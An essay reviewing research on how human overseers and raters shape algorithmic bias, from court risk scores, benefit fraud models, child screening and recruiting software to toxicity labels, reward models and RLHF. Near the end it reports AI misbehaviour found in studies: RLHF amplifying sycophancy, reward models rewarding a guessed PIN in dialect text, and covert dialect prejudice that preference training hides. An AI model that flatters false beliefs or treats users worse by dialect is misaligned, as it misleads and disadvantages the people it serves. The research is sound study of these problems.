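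The checklist left out race, but white defendants were still 11 percentage points more likely to qualify for diversion than Black defendants facing the same sentence under the state's guidelines, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019). Previous imprisonment, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores.

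To find out whether the score changed anything, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Those just below were 6 points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So the recommendation mattered, but judges followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where it called for diversion. (Many sentences came out of plea deals, so the "judges" here are partly prosecutors.)

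To measure the tool's effect on racial disparities, the researchers compared the two years before it arrived with the two years after. They calculated how much the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants changed in cases that qualified for a risk score, then subtracted the change in cases that didn't. They found no sign that the tool had widened the gap statewide, but they couldn't rule out that it had lengthened Black defendants' sentences by up to 12 percent relative to white defendants'.

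The results were worse for Black defendants in the courts of judges who seemed to respond most to the recommendation. Relative to white defendants, their chance of being locked up rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by about 17 percent, though only the second result is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Stevenson and Doleac call it a red flag but hesitate to generalise, partly because judges who respond to a risk score may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

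Judges also departed from the tool differently depending on the defendant's race. Among people who hadn't qualified for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant it anyway if the defendant was Black. The racial difference wasn't significant among those who had qualified. In a broader comparison, Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to a later version of the paper estimates that Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than white defendants with the same judge, risk score and guideline sentence. The estimate also adjusts for a second prediction of reoffending, which Stevenson and Doleac built and which did use race. So even if judges correctly thought that the official score understated Black defendants' risk, that would not explain the gap.

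Judges who had always sentenced Black defendants more harshly, and continued to, would produce the same figures as selective adherence. The state never calculated risk scores for people sentenced before the tool existed, so there are no equivalent earlier figures for comparison. The statewide result fits a long-standing disparity better than selective adherence, since the racial gap hardly changed when the tool was introduced.

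Virginia's judges limited the tool's effect most when it came to age. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation found that if judges had always followed the tool, defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. The actual increase was 4 points, which put the result between that of the judges alone and that of the tool alone. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they kept doing so even when the tool counted it as a risk.

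In the same simulation, Black defendants' relative chance of being locked up would have risen by 3.7 points, but the increase is smaller and no longer statistically significant if people with a low score and a long guideline sentence get a short jail term instead of none. Removing the judges' discretion would therefore not obviously have helped Black defendants, despite how the judges used it. Strict adherence would, however, have reduced incarceration overall, according to Stevenson and Doleac's published article (2024).

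### Bail in Kentucky

The best field evidence of amplification comes from Kentucky. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied more than 130,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer phoned a judge, described the case and gave the defendant's risk level, which was based on a 12-question checklist. The judge never saw the defendant and decided within minutes.

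In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release people with a low or moderate risk level without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, so judges got new advice based on a prediction they could already see. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk".

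Albright compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones, and estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Among defendants who qualified for the recommendation, the two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates before it was introduced. Afterwards, the rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants, although the recommendation was the same for both groups.

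The raw figures for all defendants give the three measurements, or nearly.

| Who decides | Gap in lenient bail, in favour of white defendants |
|---|---|
| Judges with the risk level but no recommendation | 1.4 |
| The recommendation, always followed | 3.3 |
| Judges with the recommendation | 9.3 |

The joint gap is larger than either of the others. The first row doesn't quite show judges deciding alone, because they could already ask for the risk level (Albright estimates that they used it in about 81 percent of cases). But the test is of the new recommendation, and the gap opened up when that was introduced.

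Most of this happened without any judge treating Black and white defendants differently. For example, a rural judge might see 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and a city judge 20 white and 80 Black ones. Both give lenient bail to 30 percent of each group. Once they see the recommendation, the rural judge raises that rate to 50 percent for both groups, and the city judge raises it to 35 percent. Across both courts, 47 percent of white defendants and 38 percent of Black defendants now get lenient bail, a gap of 9 points where there was none before.

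Kentucky is much like this. In over half its counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the figure is above 30 percent. When Albright modeled each judge's response to the recommendation separately, the racial difference in its effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher had a response about 4 points weaker.

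Albright suggests that judges in those counties respond less because the recommendation protects them less from blame. Kentucky's judges face elections, and a judge who releases somebody who then commits a violent crime can say that the legislature recommended it. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac much the same about low risk scores. That excuse may not work so well in places with more Black defendants, where Albright suspects the public looks harder at lenient decisions. If so, prejudice could still be behind the gap, but it would be the voters' prejudice. Albright also tried other explanations, including the judges' experience, their race and local crime rates, and none removed the pattern. However, the pattern lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so something else about cities could be responsible.

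Whatever the reason, training judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would have done little about it. The recommendation helped Black defendants get lenient bail more often than before, but as with Groh's skin disease tool, the gap grew because the other group gained more.

Judges of all kinds often ignored the advice. About 90 percent of defendants qualified for lenient bail, but Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on the same reform, report that the share released before trial rose by only 4 percentage points.

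### Are the overrides any good?

A judge who overrides a tool may have information the tool lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) set out to measure how often that is true, using bail decisions. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers developed their own method for handling the missing outcomes of people whom judges kept in jail.

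In one study, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The first of these figures is a problem for anyone who relies on a human in the loop to catch errors, but it doesn't by itself mean that the judges were prejudiced. "No better than random" describes how well their overrides picked out risky people. A judge could do this badly while treating both races alike, or because they were going by race, and the accuracy score would look the same either way.

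The 10 percent of judges are some of the best evidence that a person can correct a model in practice, since they made its decisions fairer without making them less accurate. They also show that overseers can differ too much for an average to describe them well. A court that gave all its judges the same freedom to override the model would get a little good judgment and a lot of noise. The study compares judges using an algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show how either group of judges would have done without one.

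### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and used a model to give each application a risk score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing why the model had scored them highly. They could then stop the payments and demand back everything a family had received, sometimes over a missing signature or a small error in the paperwork. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

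Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who surveyed civil servants soon after the scandal brought down the government, note that the model used nationality to predict risk. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this was discriminatory, and that officials had also discriminated in the way they used nationality in their own investigations of organised fraud. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

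The authority found discrimination by both the model and the people. The outcome can't show how much of the harm came from each, though people often cite the scandal as a case of a faulty algorithm or of officials who trusted one too much.

Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch families claim the allowance and are equally likely to make mistakes. In one case, the model flags 50 Dutch and 200 non-Dutch families, and even-handed officials demand repayment from a tenth of those flagged in each group, or 5 Dutch and 20 non-Dutch families. In another, the model flags 100 families from each group, and prejudiced officials demand repayment from 5 Dutch and 20 non-Dutch families. The totals are identical, but the officials adopted the model's disparity in the first case and added their own to a fair model in the second.

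A full log of flags and decisions would distinguish these two versions but wouldn't settle the matter. Officials who know a file has a high score may look harder for mistakes in it, so their decisions aren't independent of the model's. Nobody ran the scheme without the model for comparison. Most families it never flagged weren't checked, so their mistakes aren't in the records. A model trained on those records would predict that non-Dutch families make four times as many mistakes.

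The rules were also harsh. Even an unprejudiced official who applied them as written to the files the model had selected could have ruined a family over a trivial error.

### Child protection in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is the usual example of overseers who made an algorithm fairer. Since 2016, county staff who take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records to predict whether a child will later be removed from home. Staff weigh the score against the caller's account and decide whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending someone to investigate.

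*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of workers' screening decisions with the results of following the algorithm's score alone. Following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the screen-in rates for Black and white children. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 percentage points.

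In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for information the tool lacked. County records contain a lot about families who have used public services and little about those who haven't. A poor family can therefore get a high score even when the call is about something minor, which a worker who has heard the call can recognize.

Earlier evidence from the same county supports the idea that workers notice when the tool is wrong. A technical fault made the tool show incorrect scores for some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. This contradicts a simple account of automation bias, in which workers follow whatever score they see, but the finding isn't about race.

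The fall from 20 to 9 is a flawed measure of fairness because it compares all the Black and white children in the calls, not children in equal danger. If neighbours and teachers report Black families on weaker grounds, the right gap might be zero or even reversed, with Black families investigated less often than white families. If Black children in the calls really were in more danger, the gap could have narrowed partly because some children who needed help didn't get it. This is hard to settle from the records because the county learns much less about families it doesn't investigate. The tool's target, removal, isn't a neutral measure either, since the same agency helps decide which children to remove and can hardly remove a child it has never investigated.

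The "algorithm alone" is also hypothetical, because the county never let the score decide every case, and the size of the gap depends on where one imagines the cutoff. The comparison also lacks the decisions workers would have made without the tool. A team that mostly ignored the score would also have had a smaller gap than the score's, much like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The county's workers corrected the algorithm in that their decisions were more equal than its own would have been, but it's less clear that Black families were better off than they would have been without the tool.

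Grimon and Mills (2022) ran a better test in *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, a trial that randomly varied whether child protection workers could see an algorithm's score. Access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries and narrowed the racial gap in families' contact with the agency. Hospitals also treat children whom the agency never investigated, so using their data avoids much of the problem of missing outcomes and makes the trial more convincing than the larger set of records from Allegheny County.

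### Recruiters and their software

The Danish comparison by Kaya and Bogers has all three measurements for 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters work for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, and contact people in its CV database who might suit a vacancy. A recommender system lists 100 candidates for each job. Recruiters can go through the list before searching the database themselves, or skip it.

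Kaya and Bogers divided the chance that a woman in the database was contacted by the chance for a man, so a ratio of 1 means equality. To calculate this ratio for the system alone, they assumed that Jobindex contacted as many of its top candidates as the recruiter had.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender system alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
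| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates | 0.85 |
| Of these, picked from the list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found in later searches | 0.88 |

The recruiters corrected the system, and those who used it also did better than those who didn't. (Kaya and Bogers give the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 as 0.063. It is 0.041. The larger number is the difference between 0.876, for the later searches, and 0.813.)

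They conclude that the combination is more than the sum of its parts. But the recruiters chose when to use the list, and the system's recommendations suggest that those jobs were different from the start. The system's ratio was 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't use it. Oversight didn't cause that difference of about 0.03, which is nearly as big as the 0.04 by which recruiters who used the list outperformed the rest.

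Describing the recruiters as correcting a gender bias is also odd, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. They could have guessed some candidates' gender from their careers. Or they may have been better than the system at spotting suitable people, many of whom were women. The system learned from how candidates had responded to recruiters' earlier messages, some of which date from when recruiters could still see names and photos. It may have picked up a preference for men from those older choices, a preference that recruiters could no longer act on as easily once names and photos were hidden.

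The later searches may have been more equal than the picks from the list for another reason. Once a recruiter has taken the best people from a list with too many men on it, the suitable candidates left in the database will include relatively more women. But that couldn't explain why the picks and searches together were more equal than the choices of recruiters who skipped the list.

The ratios compare all the women in the database with all the men, whether or not they could do the job. If fewer women are plumbers, an unprejudiced search for plumbers will contact fewer women. Kaya and Bogers partly address this by comparing men and women within occupations. Men were still over-represented in 85 percent of the 87 job categories, and among plumbers and sheet metal workers, a woman was 0.66 times as likely as a man to be contacted. But they don't break these figures down by whether the recruiter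 used the list, and people in the same occupation can still differ in experience.

Jobindex knows whether candidates replied, but not who got hired. About 15 percent of the people contacted responded positively. Jobs with a more equal list got very slightly more positive replies, so there's no sign that recruiters gave up quality for equality, though a positive reply doesn't show that a candidate would be good at the job.

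*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2023) reports two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. In one, the researchers varied whether the people assessing applicants saw an AI system's scores, which avoided the problem of recruiters choosing when to use the AI. Assessors rated women lower than men without the scores, but the gap closed when they saw them. In the other experiment, women were more likely to finish an application when they knew that an AI would assess it, and a survey suggested that they expected less bias from it than from a human. A company that compared only the ratings of completed applications would miss this effect, because the women who gave up halfway wouldn't be in its records.

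## How do raters' prejudices get into the models they help to train?

Suppose raters are comparing two kinds of answer a chatbot might give the refused mortgage applicant. One advises contesting the decision, and the other advises saving for a few years and trying again. Four raters out of five prefer the advice to contest 70 percent of the time, whatever the user's name. The fifth also prefers it 70 percent of the time when the name sounds white, but only 20 percent of the time when the name sounds Black.

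If each comparison goes to one randomly chosen rater, raters will prefer the fighting answer in 70 percent of comparisons with white-sounding names and 60 percent of those with Black-sounding names. To predict these choices accurately, a reward model has to score the fighting answer about 0.85 points higher than the other answer in the first case and 0.41 points higher in the second. Training then pushes the chatbot harder towards the fighting answer when the name sounds white. How far its answers end up differing depends partly on how strongly the developers train it to maximise the reward model's scores.

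The fifth rater's prejudice won't always have that effect. If both answers in a pair advise contesting the refusal, raters can't express the preference, and if users never give their names, nothing triggers it. The reward model may also fail to connect the preference with names, perhaps because few prompts contain one. If white- and Black-sounding names were equally common, it would then learn that raters prefer the fighting answer 65 percent of the time, and the chatbot would become slightly more timid with everybody.

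Researchers have mostly studied one step of this path at a time, and they began with a simpler kind of rating.

### Labels for offensive language

Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, and developers train these classifiers on posts that raters have labelled. In 2019, a widely used one called Perspective, from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent. The first is an ordinary, inoffensive sentence in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. (Some of the papers below call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English.)

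In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such scores in two collections of labelled tweets, with about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets respectively. They used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to have labelled it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

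Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged 46 percent of those in African American English as offensive, and 9 percent of those in the English typical of white users. Among tweets that raters had not called abusive, the second flagged 26 percent and 4.5 percent as abusive, respectively.

Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed this. The first classifier correctly labelled 94 percent of the tweets in African American English and only 88 percent of the others. For both figures to hold, raters must have labelled nearly nine in ten of the tweets in the dialect offensive, so a classifier that flagged almost all of them would usually match the raters' labels.

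The correlation doesn't prove that the raters were prejudiced, because it also depends on which tweets they saw. The smaller collection came from searching Twitter for terms in a database of hate speech, which probably picked up many tweets in which Black users used words that are insults when outsiders say them. However, the classifiers also treated ordinary tweets unequally. The first classifier flagged tweets by self-identified African Americans about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white people. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

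An experiment in the same paper by Sap and colleagues gives more evidence about the raters. Separate groups of online workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five people per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, and the researchers asked a third to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

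| What raters saw | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Prompt to consider the author's race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

The tweets were the same, so a change in the instructions seems to have removed more than a quarter of the "offensive to anyone" labels. Perhaps the first group misread an unfamiliar dialect. Or perhaps, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, the other groups disliked the tweets just as much but didn't want to look prejudiced. They didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment can't show how much less biased a classifier trained on them would have been.

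### Which raters?

In a second paper, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured raters' beliefs as well as their race and politics. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, including five in African American English and five with racist content, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". The raters also answered questions, based on the Modern Racism Scale, about whether racial inequality exists and whether they resent minorities.

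Raters who scored high on racist beliefs were much less likely to call the racist posts racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the questionnaire scores account for about a third of the differences between raters. High scorers rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences. They didn't rate those posts as significantly more offensive.

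In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The link between raters' racist beliefs and their ratings of these posts narrowly missed statistical significance for offensiveness and was absent for racism. The paper's abstract reports that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic, but the evidence for this is weak, and far weaker than the evidence that they overlook racism against Black people.

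White and Black raters didn't differ in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. They differed a little on racist posts, which Black raters scored at 3.85 out of 5 and white raters at 3.59. A company that hired more Black raters without changing anything else might therefore see less improvement than it expected.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their raters' judgments. For racist posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the judgments of raters who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the judgments of those who held fewer. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them could be chance (p = .056). The comparison also can't show how Perspective's scores came to be closer to one group's judgments, because these raters hadn't labelled its training data.

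The collections from these years rarely recorded who had rated what, so it is usually impossible to tell who disagreed or whose view won when developers averaged the labels. Later collections record more about their raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) mentions two, DICES and OpenConvos, that include some demographic details, and its own dataset links every rating to a profile of the rater. The profile covers age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics, and raters were invited to describe their values in their own words. But PRISM has no questionnaire on prejudice, although the 2021 results suggest that beliefs predict ratings better than race does.

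### Who chooses the chatbot?

For PRISM, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models in late 2023 and scored their answers. Their rankings of the models depended on where they lived. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than it did overall, and one version of Mistral ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

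Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who asks 100 people to choose a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 Americans, took each group's favourite model, and checked how much other participants had liked it. When the group was all white, the population tended to be happier with the choice than when the group was representative, but non-white people were less happy. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white group.

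This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the white raters were prejudiced. People can prefer different models because of the models' tone, length or willingness to discuss politics, so a group can end up with a chatbot it likes less even if nobody thinks less of that group. PRISM also examines only the choice between finished models, and doesn't train one reward model on one group's ratings and another on everybody's.

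### What do the ratings reward?

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a way to find out what raters reward without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers that raters had compared, they turned both answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data down into a few recognisable features, on these differences. On average, a pair differed on only four of the network's 32 features. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of being preferred, adjusting for length.

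Models would learn conflicting preferences from the seven datasets in the study. On LMArena, a website where visitors choose between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. The two datasets differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the conflict.

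In a dataset called Community Alignment, raters' politics predicted how they felt about answers that emphasise environmental sustainability, and their country predicted how they felt about answers that promote "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices". Movva and colleagues report that these links are statistically reliable but don't give their size or direction, and they didn't analyse raters' race.

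Their method would also miss the fifth rater from the mortgage example. It compares the two answers but leaves out the user's question, because adding the question didn't improve its predictions. That rater's preference depends on a name in the question, so across all users the method would show only a mild preference for the fighting answer.

A reward model can also learn to penalize a topic that its raters never disliked. Raters in Community Alignment strongly marked down answers that mentioned sustainability, although 75 percent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. They seem to have done so because sustainability was irrelevant to the request. For instance, somebody who asked for help choosing a formal outfit got a lecture on renting clothes to protect the planet. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might learn to penalize the topic even where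 it is relevant. Similarly, raters might mark down answers that bring up a user's ethnicity for no reason, and the reward model might learn to mark down any answer that mentions ethnicity, including advice on how to report racial discrimination.

Movva and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence here that individual judgments shape a reward model, because they changed some labels and trained again. They first trained a reward model on LMArena's votes and tested whether it could pick the safe answer out of four. It did so 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They then reversed 1,000 votes in which people had most clearly preferred harmful content to a refusal, and retrained the model from the same starting point. It now picked the safe answer 46.2 percent of the time, with no loss on other tasks. So a limited number of consistent labels can decide what a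 reward model does on a particular kind of question, even if they don't come from most of the raters.

### Dialect in reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. It took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules that change grammar and spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model correctly preferred an answer that refused to guess when the text was in the original English, but preferred the answer "1234" in the translation.

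All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. Mire and colleagues describe this as worse agreement with human preferences, but people chose only some of the "better" answers. For other pairs, the test's creators assumed that a strong model's answer was better than a weak model's.

The models also gave lower scores to translated answers than to the originals. The effect was moderate to large, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages relative to the spread of scores) of 0.44 to 1.03. But flaws in the translations may explain part of the gap. Speakers of the dialect gave text produced by the spelling-change rules 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer has "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model could penalize as a typo.

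Results were mixed for text that people had written. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets in African American English and human rewrites of them in standard English. Six reward models scored the standard English significantly higher, nine scored the African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test is also imperfect, because tweets aren't answers to a prompt and the researchers had to leave the prompt empty. A fairer test would use answers to real questions, written by speakers of the dialect.

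The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English when the prompts were in African American English. This is less clearly a fault, since users may not want a chatbot to imitate them. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) reported a less consistent pattern. Elle gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both standard and African American English, with the same correct answer following both versions of each problem. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but which version scored higher depended on the task.

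| Type of problem | Average lead for standard English |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All of these effects are small, and the direction changed with the underlying language model. The Allen Institute for AI's reward model favoured standard English by 0.41 points when built on the basic version of Llama 8B, but favoured African American English by 0.19 points when built on the version trained to follow instructions.

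These results contradict *Rejected Dialects* less than they seem to, because Mire and colleagues compared answers in different dialects, whereas Elle kept the answer the same and changed the dialect of the question. A chatbot in training learns from how the scores of its possible answers to the same question compare. If a reward model adds 0.4 points to every answer when the question is in standard English, the extra points cancel out and the chatbot learns nothing from them. Elle scored only the correct answer, so the study can't show whether a question's dialect changes the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. The 4-point drop that Mire and colleagues found is more relevant to that gap, despite their imperfect translations.

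Neither study had any information about raters. Mire and colleagues suggest that preference data contain too little African American English, which would explain the lower accuracy even if no rater were prejudiced.

### What raters can't see

A reward model affects users only through the chatbot it helps to train. Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King tested language models for prejudice in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Elle cites their work as showing that, after preference training, models can be covertly prejudiced against African American English without being overtly prejudiced. Such a model might write nothing hostile about Black people and still make a worse decision about somebody who writes in the dialect. According to Mire and colleagues, the same research suggests that training on feedback can hide racial biases from earlier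 training without removing them.

This is plausible because of how raters work. A rater can easily mark down a racist answer shown beside a polite one. But raters compare two answers to the same user, and covert prejudice only shows up when one compares answers to different users. Even a perfectly fair rater can't tell that the chatbot would have given the mortgage applicant better advice if his name had sounded white. Raters who leave a disparity from the base policy in place are adopting it, much like the Greek teachers who let an AI's harsh marks stand.

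Newer tests of dialect have focused on accuracy. Elle found that Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved fewer reasoning problems in African American English than in standard English. In a further test of smaller models, the dialect lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Scrambling letters or translating the problems into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points, even though the models' internal representations of the African American English versions were closer to those of the originals. Giving some users worse help is a disparity, but a model could have it without the covert prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues studied, or have the prejudice without the disparity.

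### Raters, instructions or earlier training?

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. That model has already learned, during pretraining, to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Any bias in the finished reward model could therefore come from pretraining rather than from the raters.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models can inherit values from the language models they are built on. They had reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Google's Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way after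 pretraining.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on top of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two models' values narrowed early in training but then stopped narrowing, and it was still there after about 77,000 comparisons. With about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, it mostly disappeared, but reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the others. Another team's reward models, trained by a different method on more than 630,000 comparisons, still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma.

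A reward model can keep values from its pretraining even after it is trained on tens of thousands of raters' choices. Christian and colleagues didn't test prejudice against groups, and a stereotype might be easier or harder to train away than a preference for freedom over love. But their results make it unsafe to infer raters' views from a reward model's scores. A bias can also enter the chatbot twice, through the reward model and through the base policy, since both are pretrained.

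There is direct evidence that models handle dialects differently before anyone rates their output. Elle found that all nine of the base models tested were worse at predicting text in African American English than in standard English. On average, they gave each actual next piece of text a little over half the probability they gave in standard English. This is unfamiliarity rather than hostility, but it could lead a reward model to treat the dialect as poor writing.

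An experiment could separate the possible causes. Researchers would write pairs of answers to the same questions, randomly vary the user's name or dialect, and have two groups of raters, one high and one low on a measure of prejudice, judge every pair. They would train a separate reward model on each group's choices, and would do this with two different starting language models. The invented results below show how many percentage points more often each reward model prefers the fighting answer when the user's name sounds white.

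| Starting model | Less prejudiced raters | More prejudiced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 4 | 10 |
| Language model B | 1 | 7 |

Here the more prejudiced raters add 6 points with either starting model, and model A adds 3 points with either group of raters. To test the effect of the instructions, the researchers would randomly give half of each group the usual instructions and the other half instructions to consider the user's dialect or background, then train separate models on each half's choices. They would also need to repeat each training run several times, since two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

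Researchers can't assign prejudice at random as they can instructions, and people who score high on a racism scale may also differ in age, politics or how carefully they work. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the labels directly, but that method shows only what prejudiced labels would do, not how many of them real raters produce.

Each of the studies above supplies one part of this design. In 2019, Sap and colleagues varied the instructions, and Kirk and colleagues varied the raters, but neither trained a new model on the resulting ratings. Movva and colleagues changed the labels and retrained a model, and Christian and colleagues changed the starting model, but both used existing ratings. None of them compared models trained on prejudiced raters' choices with models trained on unprejudiced raters' choices. The claim that prejudiced raters make chatbots prejudiced therefore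 rests on a chain of separate findings. The first link is the weakest, because there is little evidence of how often raters treat users differently when they compare chatbots' answers.

### Raters that are themselves AI models

Kirk and colleagues note that the high cost of human ratings encourages developers to simulate human raters with language models. Lambert says these models now supply an unknown share of preference data.

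Two of the 17 models in *Rejected Dialects*, both from the Allen Institute for AI, were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than people scored the answers. Their results were similar to those of the other models. Their accuracy fell by 5 and 6 points in the translated test, and they gave lower scores to answers translated into African American English (effects of 0.48 and 0.93). With text written by people, one showed no clear preference and the other gave higher scores to African American English. So a reward model can mark down the dialect, at least in translation, even when no human rated its preference data. Human raters may still have introduced prejudice into other datasets, and GPT-4 was itself trained on human feedback.

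An AI rater is easier to check than a person. Researchers can give it the same pair of answers thousands of times and change only the user's name, whereas a person would soon notice the test. But if an AI rater is prejudiced, its prejudice affects every comparison it makes. In the mortgage example, one prejudiced rater out of five lowered the preference for the fighting answer from 70 to 60 percent when the name sounded Black. If an AI model with the same prejudice made all the comparisons, the preference would fall to 20 percent.

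## When does training make raters' bias larger than it was?

Training a chatbot on a prejudiced rater's choices can make it favor the rater's preferred answers much more often than the rater did.

Researchers have studied this effect most closely for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Sycophancy is easier to measure than prejudice because it shows up in a single answer. A chatbot that agrees with a user that unused muscle turns into fat is wrong, whoever the user is. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such agreement more common. Their first theorems hold for any trait of an answer, including a stereotype, but they tested only agreement, so applying their results to prejudice is an extrapolation.

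### How training multiplies a preference

If RLHF strikes the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the base policy, the result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the base policy's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the answer's score. $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high-scoring answers, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

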